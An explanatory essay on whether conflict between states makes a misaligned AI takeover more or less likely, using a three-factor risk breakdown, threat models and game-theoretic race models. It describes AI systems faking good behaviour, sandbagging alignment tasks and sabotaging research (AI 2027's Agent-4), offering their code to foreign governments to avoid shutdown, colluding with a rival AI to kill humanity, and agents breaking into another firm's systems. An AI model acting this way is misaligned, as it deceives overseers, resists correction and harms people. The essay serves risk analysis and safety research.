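# Does human conflict make a misaligned AI takeover more or less likely?

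## The question and how to break it into parts

Whether human conflict makes a misaligned AI takeover more or less likely is a question for both AI safety research and international relations. AI safety researchers worry that future systems could pursue goals nobody wanted and resist correction. Scholars of international relations study how rivalry and war affect government decisions. Companies and governments are building ever more capable AI systems in a violent period. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a series that begins in 1946 (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*).

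Conflict could raise or lower the risk of a misaligned AI takeover. A government at war may hand more decisions to AI systems and spend less time checking them. But it may also guard its computers more closely and distrust software it does not understand.

### Terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, also counts goals that conflict with society's intentions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of alignment. The relevant one here, which the paper ties to takeover, concerns systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the real world.

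Misalignment can arise without anyone's bad intent. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. The reward only approximates what the developers intend, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so the difference between them shows only when the system is in use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe both problems in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also cite an incident from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to restrain them, but seizing power would take far more than cheating on a test.

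An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, a system running a country's military communications might copy itself to computers abroad, lock out the officers who could switch it off, and keep them out for good by threatening to shut down the power grid. That would be a takeover, or the start of one. A blackout that engineers repair within a week would not be, and neither would a coup by a general whose AI systems obey him. Kempkey and her co-authors use a broader term, "loss of control", which covers any case in which operators can no longer reliably predict, constrain or override a system that acts with substantial autonomy.

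Conflict means hostility between human groups, and it ranges from rivalry to arms races to war. The United States and China are rivals, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. War is organised fighting, as in Ukraine. Competition between companies is separate from conflict in this sense. An AI developer might bring a launch forward by a month because another is about to release a better model, and this would continue even if every state were on good terms with its neighbours.

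### What the question compares

The question is whether more hostility between states or other groups would raise or lower the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by a fixed date, say 2040. Hostility increases when, for example, a rivalry becomes an arms race or an arms race becomes a war. The comparison starts from the world as it is, with its present companies, laboratories and state of research, and changes only the level of hostility.

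A correlation between conflict and AI danger would not show that conflict raises the danger, because AI also affects conflict. Rendall and colleagues argue that rapid progress in AI could itself start a war, if one state feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A world with more conflict might then be more dangerous only because its AI was further along. A comparison between worlds with more and less conflict therefore has to start both from the same point.

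The question is also only about takeover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list takeover by misaligned AI and preventive war as separate catastrophic risks of a race to build human-level systems, and they warn that some AI risks may rise as others fall. A war that made takeover less likely would still do the harm that wars do.

Few authors have asked about this net effect. More have worked on related questions, which is where the vocabulary of risk factors comes from. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as something that lowers it. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats war between great powers as a risk factor for existential catastrophe overall. Nuclear war and new weapons weigh heavily in that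 judgement, so it leaves open whether war is a risk factor or a security factor for AI takeover in particular. Writers on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, have mostly asked whether takeoff would cause a nuclear war, rather than how conflict would affect the chance of AI takeover. niplav's *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024) compared racing with holding back, using a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times on randomly drawn inputs. To the writer's own surprise, racing came out ahead. But a government can race or hold back at any given level of hostility, so the result doesn't show how hostility itself affects the chance of takeover.

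In the closest study, Kempkey and her colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other fighting short of a clash between great powers may raise the expected harm from loss of control over AI. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses, and it applies only if the warring parties obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. They give no numbers because they think rough figures would give false precision. They do not estimate the effect of great power conflict.

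### Three factors

For a misaligned AI to take over by the end date, three things must happen.

1. A misaligned system gains consequential access: permissions, information or control over equipment that would let it do serious and lasting damage.
2. Having that access, the system tries to take over.
3. The attempt succeeds.

The probability of a takeover is the product of the three:

P(takeover) = P(access) × P(attempt, given access) × P(success, given an attempt)

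This breakdown does not assume that the factors are independent, because each of the last two is conditional on the ones before it. It simplifies by treating takeover as one chain of events, when many systems in many countries might gain access at different times.

The middle factor is the least familiar. The usual argument for expecting an attempt is that power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system with nearly any unwanted goal would have a reason to seek them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think this argument deserves at least to be taken seriously. They answer several objections, including that specialisation has benefits, so narrower systems may be more useful. The evidence is inconclusive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be very sure either that power-seeking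 by misaligned systems is a grave danger to humanity's survival or that it is no danger at all.

### The channels

Conflict can reach these factors by at least seven routes.

| Channel | What happens | Factors it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Less safety work | Developers cut research and testing to keep up with an enemy | Raises access; may raise success, if tools for monitoring AI come late |
| More autonomous use | Armies and ministries give systems wider permissions and fewer human checks | Raises access and success |
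| Suspicion and hardening | States guard models, computers and staff, and trust machines less | Lowers success; lowers access where officials withhold permissions |
| Hostile testing | Enemies attack each other's systems and expose faults | Lowers access and success if the owners repair the faults; theft and tampering can raise both |
| Common fear | Rivals see uncontrolled AI as a danger to both and accept limits | Lowers access |
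| Disrupted chip supply | War or blockade cuts off the processors that AI development needs | Delays access |
| Diverted attention | The war takes up leaders, experts and money | Raises access and success if oversight suffers |

Race models, which treat developers as players trading safety for speed, deal with the first channel. Kempkey and her colleagues cover that one and much of the second and last. On the first, they argue that alignment takes time and money, so a party that fears defeat more than it fears its own AI will deploy it early. They concede that war might have the opposite effect, since a failure in battle can be ruinous and commanders may prefer a slower system they can rely on. They are also unsure whether war adds any haste beyond what ordinary competition in AI would produce. This matters for the comparison because the calmer world would have that competition too.

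They think the argument about autonomous use is strongest in fragile states worn down by a long war. Officials leave or die, money runs short, and an AI system can fill posts in intelligence, administration and coordination. In those posts, the system learns more about its surroundings, can issue orders, and acts with fewer people watching. If it assists officials instead of replacing them, the effect may shrink or reverse.

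Conflict can also make a takeover attempt harder to stop. Outside monitors may lack reliable information from a war zone. Even with that information, they may be unable to trace the trouble to a misaligned system, or they may trace it and find that nobody has both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. Satellite images and other open sources would help with the lack of information, which is why Kempkey and her colleagues suspect that the lack of authority and access is the larger problem. The benefit of hardening therefore has to be weighed against the loss of access, since a state may protect its own systems well but have no way into a rival's.

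None of the seven channels acts mainly on the second factor, but conflict could still change it. States that want influence abroad may train systems to pursue power on their behalf, which may make those systems readier to pursue power for themselves. Rendall and colleagues also describe a possible standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to move first. Tighter security could therefore provoke an early attempt, or it could postpone one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a clever misaligned system might fake good behaviour during and after training to gain power later. A system deterred by tight security could therefore still make an attempt once security loosens.

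### A worked example

The figures here are invented only to show how the factors combine. Suppose that without added conflict the chance of access is 0.2, the chance of an attempt given access is 0.5, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.2. The chance of a takeover is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

Suppose conflict raises the chance of access from 0.2 to 0.3, because armed forces deploy AI systems sooner and more widely, while tighter security lowers the chance of success.

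| Case | Access | Attempt | Success | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less conflict | 0.30 less a third, i.e. 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2% |
| More conflict, no hardening | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 3% |
| More conflict, modest hardening | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.25% |
| More conflict, strong hardening | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.5% |

Modest hardening removes most of the added risk but still leaves the world slightly worse off, while strong hardening more than makes up for the wider access. To break even, the chance of success must fall by a third, from 0.2 to about 0.133, because access has grown by a factor of 1.5. In general, if access rises by a fraction r, the chance of success must fall by a fraction r ÷ (1 + r) to cancel it, so doubling access requires halving the chance of success. If conflict also raised the chance of an attempt from 0.5 to 0.6, the break-even chance of success would be about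 0.111, which is 44% below 0.2.

This result doesn't depend on the 2% baseline. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree on whether conflict raises or lowers that risk, as long as they agree on the proportion by which conflict changes each factor. The baseline does affect how many percentage points the risk changes by.

This has a limit, because no probability can exceed 1. If the probability of access is already 0.8, conflict cannot raise it by half. And if a vastly superior system could defeat any defence, as some accounts of takeover assume, hardening would barely reduce its probability of success, which would stay close to 1.

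### Why delay is a separate matter

Conflict can slow AI development in some ways. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. *Thoughts on AI 2027* is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review of a scenario of very fast AI progress. It lists a superpower starting a war with its neighbour, alluding to Taiwan, among the shocks that could upset such a forecast.

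A delay lowers the first factor almost automatically when the period has an end date. If a war pushes the first dangerous systems from 2038 to 2041, the risk "by 2040" falls, even if the same systems arrive three years later and are just as dangerous. Whether the delay makes the world safer depends on what people do in those three years.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a misaligned system has a 0.2 chance of gaining access if dangerous systems arrive on schedule, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by 0.02. A three-year delay with steady research lowers it to 0.14, and with the other two factors unchanged, the risk of takeover falls from 2% to 1.4%. If the war moves the researchers to weapons work, or the chip shortage also stops their experiments, the risk stays at 2%. If the war also wrecks the institutions that inspect AI systems, the risk can rise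 above 2%.

The same condition applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

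## How the answer depends on the way a takeover would happen

Human conflict matters much more to some kinds of AI takeover than to others. An AI system strong enough to defeat all governments combined would gain little from conflict between them, while a system that needed one government's computers and protection would gain much more. AI safety researchers disagree about which threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how a takeover would happen, are realistic.

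The four threat models below differ in how fast AI ability grows and in how much the system depends on people's help or inattention. They can also occur in sequence. For example, a system might hide inside a company for a few months and later play governments off against each other.

### A fast takeoff in one laboratory

A takeoff is fast if it lasts days or months and slow if it lasts years. A fast takeoff would come from AI systems doing AI research, with each system helping to design a better one. Lukas Gloor took this possibility seriously in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) because engineers can copy a program, edit it and run it on faster hardware, but can't do any of this with a brain. He thought AI might pass from below human ability to far above it in well under a year, but he called the argument speculative and thought a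 takeoff lasting years or decades was also plausible.

The best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and they call for an immediate halt. Rendall and colleagues similarly compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. They think the only chance to stop such a system comes before it becomes superintelligent.

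On this account, conflict matters mainly before the takeoff, when it raises the chance that a misaligned system gains access. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik (2013) argued that hostility between states could lead the builders of advanced AI to take more risks and use worse judgment. Gloor described how this might happen in a laboratory. A team that keeps its system off the internet limits what the system can achieve, which lets less careful teams catch up. The closer the competition, the more tempted the team is to connect the system and hope that it behaves. After the takeoff, hostility between states makes almost no difference, because the system would defeat even a united humanity.

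How much risk haste adds depends on how hard alignment is. If a careful project would still produce a misaligned superintelligence nine times out of ten, haste multiplies the risk by at most 1.11, because a reckless project can't fail more than ten times out of ten. If a careful project would fail two times in ten and a reckless one four times, haste doubles the risk. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore expect haste to add little. On their view, conflict matters mainly because states that fear each other will find it harder to agree to halt development.

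Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, criticises the book for premises it never fully explains and examples that don't quite make sense. The premise that matters most for conflict is that no human coalition could stop the system. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt this, though it discusses a different case, in which one state uses superintelligence against another. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. A stealth attempt to disable every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads working. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck power grids and electronics across a continent, including data centres. An AI acting for itself would face many of the same obstacles. If those obstacles held, its success would not be certain, and it would matter again whether governments could agree to act against it.

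### A system that works from inside its developer

A less extreme threat model starts with a system about as capable as a very good researcher. It couldn't defeat an army, but if nobody noticed for some months, it could shape the design of its successor and sabotage research that might expose it.

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, gives the most detailed version. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about two months. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Its training rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty, so Agent-4 follows its developers' rules only where it has to. As long as it seems obedient, OpenBrain will let it design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4. It therefore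 doesn't need to break out of the data centre.

OpenBrain's researchers do find signs of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it does better on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes that monitor its internal activity also flag deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older system. A committee of managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. The main arguments are that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

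Rivalry with China affects this story at several points before the vote. The government demands security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners. It also removes staff who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they will talk to the press. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high. The company therefore loses the staff most likely to doubt Agent-4 and gives Agent-4 control over defences that might have contained it.

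Conflict therefore makes a misaligned AI more likely to gain access, because a frightened government overrides warnings. It can also make the AI less likely to succeed, because guarded buildings, isolated networks and close monitoring make it harder for the AI to work in secret. The net effect depends largely on whether the guards watch the company's own AI as closely as they watch for spies. In AI 2027, officials prepare an emergency shutdown for data centres, but they consider a rogue AI unlikely and assign a much smaller group to plan for it.

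AI 2027 is a scenario, so it shows only that its writers found a chain of events plausible. It also has a second ending that branches from the same committee meeting. In that version, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, even though the Chinese rival is just as close. A tight race makes it more tempting to keep using Agent-4 but doesn't force that decision. The less worried staff in the story also give a good reason to doubt the whole threat model, which is that an AI may not be able to do much harm if it runs on secure computers and other AIs monitor it. In the story, the monitors catch Agent-4 before it has built anything. A developer willing to act on the first serious warning would have a fair chance of stopping a takeover attempt.

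### Control that passes by delegation

Humans could lose control gradually, without a fight. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this possibility in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, institutions use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as sales or reported crime. Those goals gradually drift away from what people want, and human judgment loses its influence on events. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over that work, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

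Rivalry can drive each step of a gradual handover to AI. Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and one of them lets AI systems approve artillery strikes without waiting for an officer. Its guns can fire back in seconds, while the other side's take minutes. The second army follows, because its officers think they will lose otherwise. Both armies then let AI manage supply, because the guns use shells faster than clerks can order them, and later they let it plan operations. Ten years later few officers know how to do this work, and an army that switched its systems off would be defeated. Firms can follow a similar path when a competitor cuts costs by replacing managers with software.

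Conflict raises two of the three factors in the breakdown of takeover risk. AI systems get more access because armies and ministries give them more permissions, and a takeover is more likely to succeed because each side would lose more by taking back control. The third factor, the chance of an attempt, is hard to apply here because there may be no single moment at which any system tries to seize power.

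Christiano also expected that, near the end of the process, an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come at a time of unusual weakness, such as a conflict between states. An economy that depends on many AI systems might survive the failure of one group of them in an ordinary year, but during a war the same failure could set off others that nobody has the means to repair.

This threat model only partly fits the question. If every system does exactly what its owner asks, people may lose control through their own choices, with misaligned goals playing little part. That distinction is hard to maintain, though. Rendall and colleagues relay an argument that systems which don't put power first would be outcompeted by those that do, which could end badly even if each one obeyed its owner. Detection is also a problem, since Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for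 Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that the leading companies' tests typically concern the sudden kind.

However, a slow takeover would give people time to reconsider, and an army at war has strong reasons to avoid weapons that disobey. People would also delegate work to AI in peacetime, because software is often cheaper than staff, so a good deal of this delegation could happen without conflict.

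### Systems that need human allies

Conflict could most help an AI that is dangerous but too weak to win alone. In an example from Gloor, a system that expected its developers to shut it down could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose and much to gain. It would offer to help them dominate the world if they built a second copy and gave it their strategic resources. Few governments would be desperate enough to accept in a peaceful world, but one that was losing a war might be. In AI 2027, the officials who plan for a rogue AI worry chiefly that it will escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

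In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyzes a contest between humans and AI systems of comparable strength. He applies a standard model of war from international relations, in which two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. Let p be the AI side's chance of winning a war and d the share of the resources that the war would destroy. By fighting, the AI side expects to get p(1 − d) and humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war. If each side has an even chance and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

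Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein concentrates on three reasons.

- **Disagreement about the odds.** Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, no earlier war of this kind exists to learn from, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.
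- **Shifts in power.** AI systems tend to become more capable. A promise that an AI makes today may mean little once it is stronger, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. Some compromises shift power themselves. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker by accepting it.
- **Missing limits.** Human armies often hold back at lines that both sides recognise, such as a border, a ban on gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits work because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in exchange for ours, so a small war could easily become a total one.

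Goldstein mostly treats humanity as one side, but his model shows why human divisions matter. Suppose an AI already controls a tenth of all resources and has a 10% chance of winning a war against a united humanity. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, fighting would give the AI an expected 0.08 of the original resources. That is less than the 0.1 it has, so it does better not to attack. If the great powers are fighting each other and its chance of winning rises to 30%, its expected share from fighting rises to 0.24, and it gains by attacking. Humans could still keep the peace by offering it more than 0.24, but only if each side trusted the other to keep the bargain.

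Divisions between countries would also get in the way of the remedies. Goldstein recommends limits on how fast AI systems improve, but countries that fear falling behind a rival would find it hard to accept them. He also worries about an AI uprising in a weak state that ends with AI systems governing it, and suggests that other countries commit in advance to intervene. Great powers that back opposite sides in a civil war would struggle to make that commitment together. Finally, Goldstein argues for AI systems of many different designs, which would find it hard to act together. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of twenty people who fail to overpower one man with six bullets because they can't coordinate. But countries could just as easily fail to coordinate against AI systems.

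The AI systems on opposing sides could also make a deal with each other, as in AI 2027's race ending. In November 2027 China offers large concessions for a joint pause, partly because its leader has come to fear misalignment. The American president refuses after OpenBrain's managers ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" A month later, OpenBrain's Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it gains influence by giving good advice. During 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same case about America in Beijing. Despite their unease, commanders on both sides take humans out of the loop. In 2029 the two countries sign a treaty to replace their AI systems with a joint one meant to serve both peoples. It instead serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills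 nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The ending depends on the two AIs finding a way to combine their goals in a successor that both can trust. Nobody knows how to extract and transplant a model's values precisely enough for that, so the two systems might fight each other instead. In Gloor's example, the AI that needs an ally starts out under that ally's control. A government that receives such an offer would have good reason to suspect a trap, and might keep the copy locked up or warn other countries. It might also accept the offer and stay in charge, which would be a conquest by people. These doubts lower the chance of success, but conflict between states still makes a takeover more likely because more governments would be willing to try such an alliance. That effect would reverse only if the discovery of such an offer brought the rivals together.

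### The same crisis at two speeds

The speed of takeoff determines how many of these routes have time to affect the outcome. Suppose an American and a Chinese warship collide in the South China Sea, sailors die, and both governments put their forces on alert. In the same week, an American AI lab finds that its newest system can do most of the lab's research, and the safety team asks for a pause to investigate some odd behaviour.

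If the takeoff lasts two months, the crisis can affect the outcome mainly through one or two decisions. The White House may refuse the pause because it fears losing ground during a confrontation, or it may tell the laboratory to use the system for cyber defence. There is little time for anything else. In AI 2027, the government allows two months for security clearances alone, and armies take far longer to install new command systems. Beijing might not even know about the takeoff. Delaney expects that a takeoff over months or years would probably give China time to notice, but that a faster one could take it by surprise.

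If the takeoff lasts five years, the collision is probably one of several crises. China learns of the American progress early and works to catch up. Delaney points out that a country that can keep stealing its rival's models may never fall far behind. Both armies build AI into their planning and supply, so a misaligned system has many more places to act from and many more people it can offer to help. But there is also time to secure laboratories, find faults in the systems, improve alignment methods and negotiate limits.

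The following figures are invented to show the difference. In each case the chance of an attempt, given access, is 0.5.

| Case | Access | Success | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months, no crisis | 0.3 | 0.9 | 13.5% |
| Two months, crisis | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Five years, no crisis | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Five years, crisis, weak security | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Five years, crisis, strong security | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

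In the fast takeoff, the crisis raises the risk by a third. In the slow one, it can multiply the risk by 2.5 or reduce it slightly, depending on what governments do with the extra time. The increase is 4.5 percentage points both in the fast takeoff and in the slow takeoff with weak security. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is likely can therefore believe that conflict has a small proportional effect and still have reason to worry about it.

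### Evidence on takeoff speed

The evidence available in 2026 doesn't settle whether a takeoff would last months or years. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of AI improving AI may already be visible, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That would fit a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Even *AI 2027*, which goes from an AI that outperforms the best programmers to superintelligence in nine months, includes a similar limit. Its 300,000 fast-thinking copies of Agent-4 speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times,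 because they run short of computing power for experiments. The scenario also reports substantial uncertainty about the pace. The single-laboratory account's assumption that one company would have a clear lead already looks weaker. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, notes that several companies were close to the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it puts two American rivals only one month behind the front runner. Companies that stay close together could still all speed up at once, so this is evidence more about who would be in a takeoff than about how long it would last.

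### Sign and size of the effect

The table shows whether the arguments suggest that conflict makes a takeover more or less likely under each threat model. The sizes of these effects are judgments based on the arguments, and nobody has measured them.

| Threat model | Where conflict enters | Factors it moves | Effect on takeover risk | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff in one laboratory | Before the takeoff, through haste and the failure to agree on a halt | Access up; success stays near certain | Increase: small if alignment is very hard, larger if careful work would have succeeded | Human coalitions may keep the means to resist |
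| System inside its developer | In decisions about warnings, and in security | Access up; success down if guards also watch the AI | Moderate, in either direction | Monitoring may catch such a system whatever the state of the world |
| Control by delegation | At every step, as each side copies the other | Access and success up; attempt hardly applies | Increase, moderate to large | Cheap software would drive much of the delegation in peacetime |
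| System that needs human allies | In offers to desperate governments, and in divided resistance | All three up | Increase, probably the largest of the four | An AI that reveals itself could unite the rivals against it |

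## Formal models and an experiment on racing and safety

Most of these threat models assume that rivals who fear each other will hurry and spend less time on safety. Economists and AI researchers have tried to derive this haste. They describe a race as a game, in which each player has stated options and aims, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. These game models show which features of a rivalry lead to haste and which allow restraint, but not how governments actually behave.

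### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which sums up its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster then occurs with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

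A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without a disaster is worth 1. A team that loses to a rival who avoids disaster gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its prize is then worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

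s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ ÷ e without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to stop earlier, because a winner always gains from more safety. So

winner's safety = Δ ÷ e, capped at 1.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the same formula when they restate the model. For a lead of 0.2 it yields these results:

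| Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At enmity 0.4, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the follower would have to choose a level just below 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain by winning. If the leader had chosen 0.7, the follower could have won with a level of almost 0.5, while losing would have been worth only 0.42.

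The number of teams matters as well, because the best two of many are likely to be close together. Bova and colleagues give a formula for the average risk when chance decides each team's capability. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, it gives:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

Conflict between states would mainly affect enmity, which depends partly on hatred and partly on what the loser stands to lose. An agreement can change the second part. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half its gains, and the loser values the causes that receive the money as highly as it would value winning, enmity falls by half. With a lead of 0.2, a fall in enmity from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the risk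 of disaster from 50% to zero. Hostile states would find such a promise hard to believe. Even among firms, Bova and colleagues worry that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce its promise.

### Knowing where the rival stands

*Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising result that information also increases the danger. The effect appears in the simplest case, with two teams, enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose that neither team knows any capability, including its own. If a team with safety level s cuts it by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by about x. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains about xs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now worth x less, an average loss of x ÷ 2. The gain and loss balance at s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

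If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety at enmity 1 equals its lead. Capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, so the lead averages a third and the average risk is 67%. This knowledge makes a greater difference at enmity 0.5, where teams without it choose full safety and informed teams run an average risk of 42%. The risk rises because a team gives up nearly all safety when it learns that it is almost level with its rival.

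Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a more mixed result. Their players are two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a performance lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is about 55% when m is 1 and about 98% when m is 20.

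When two states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less because the outcome is nearly settled, but when they learn that they are close, they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless small leads are highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which the higher score always wins.

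War makes governments hide their programmes, so they tend to know less about their rivals' progress, though they also spy harder. The race for the atomic bomb shows how secrecy can add haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay. His colleagues showed this was improbable, but some worried until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany was far behind, so better information would probably have eased the race.

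Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The more the loser's work affects the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state has less reason to invest in safety that the other can undo. If two armies both deploy powerful AI, for example, one army's caution doesn't protect it from the other's mistakes.

### When two rivals can hold each other back

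In these models each player chooses its level of safety once, but real rivals can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two firms that can change speed at any time would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which to advance its capability. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability does not exceed safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's does.

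If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, which means moving exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs them (1 − g)(α − β) of growth a year and spares them the hazard. When the hazard is the same at any distance beyond safety, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds a higher threshold, (1 − g)α. A firm whose rival races loses α for each unit of capability it forgoes, and its restraint doesn't make the rival stop.

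Suppose, with invented figures in the proportions of one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, that α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances at half the top speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, the payoffs, in multiples of this year's profit, are:

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | Racing; lasting pacing fails |
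| 7% | 4.0 | 3.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing; all-out racing fails |

At 7%, the two firms face a trust dilemma, in which both would be better off pacing but each will race if it expects the other to.

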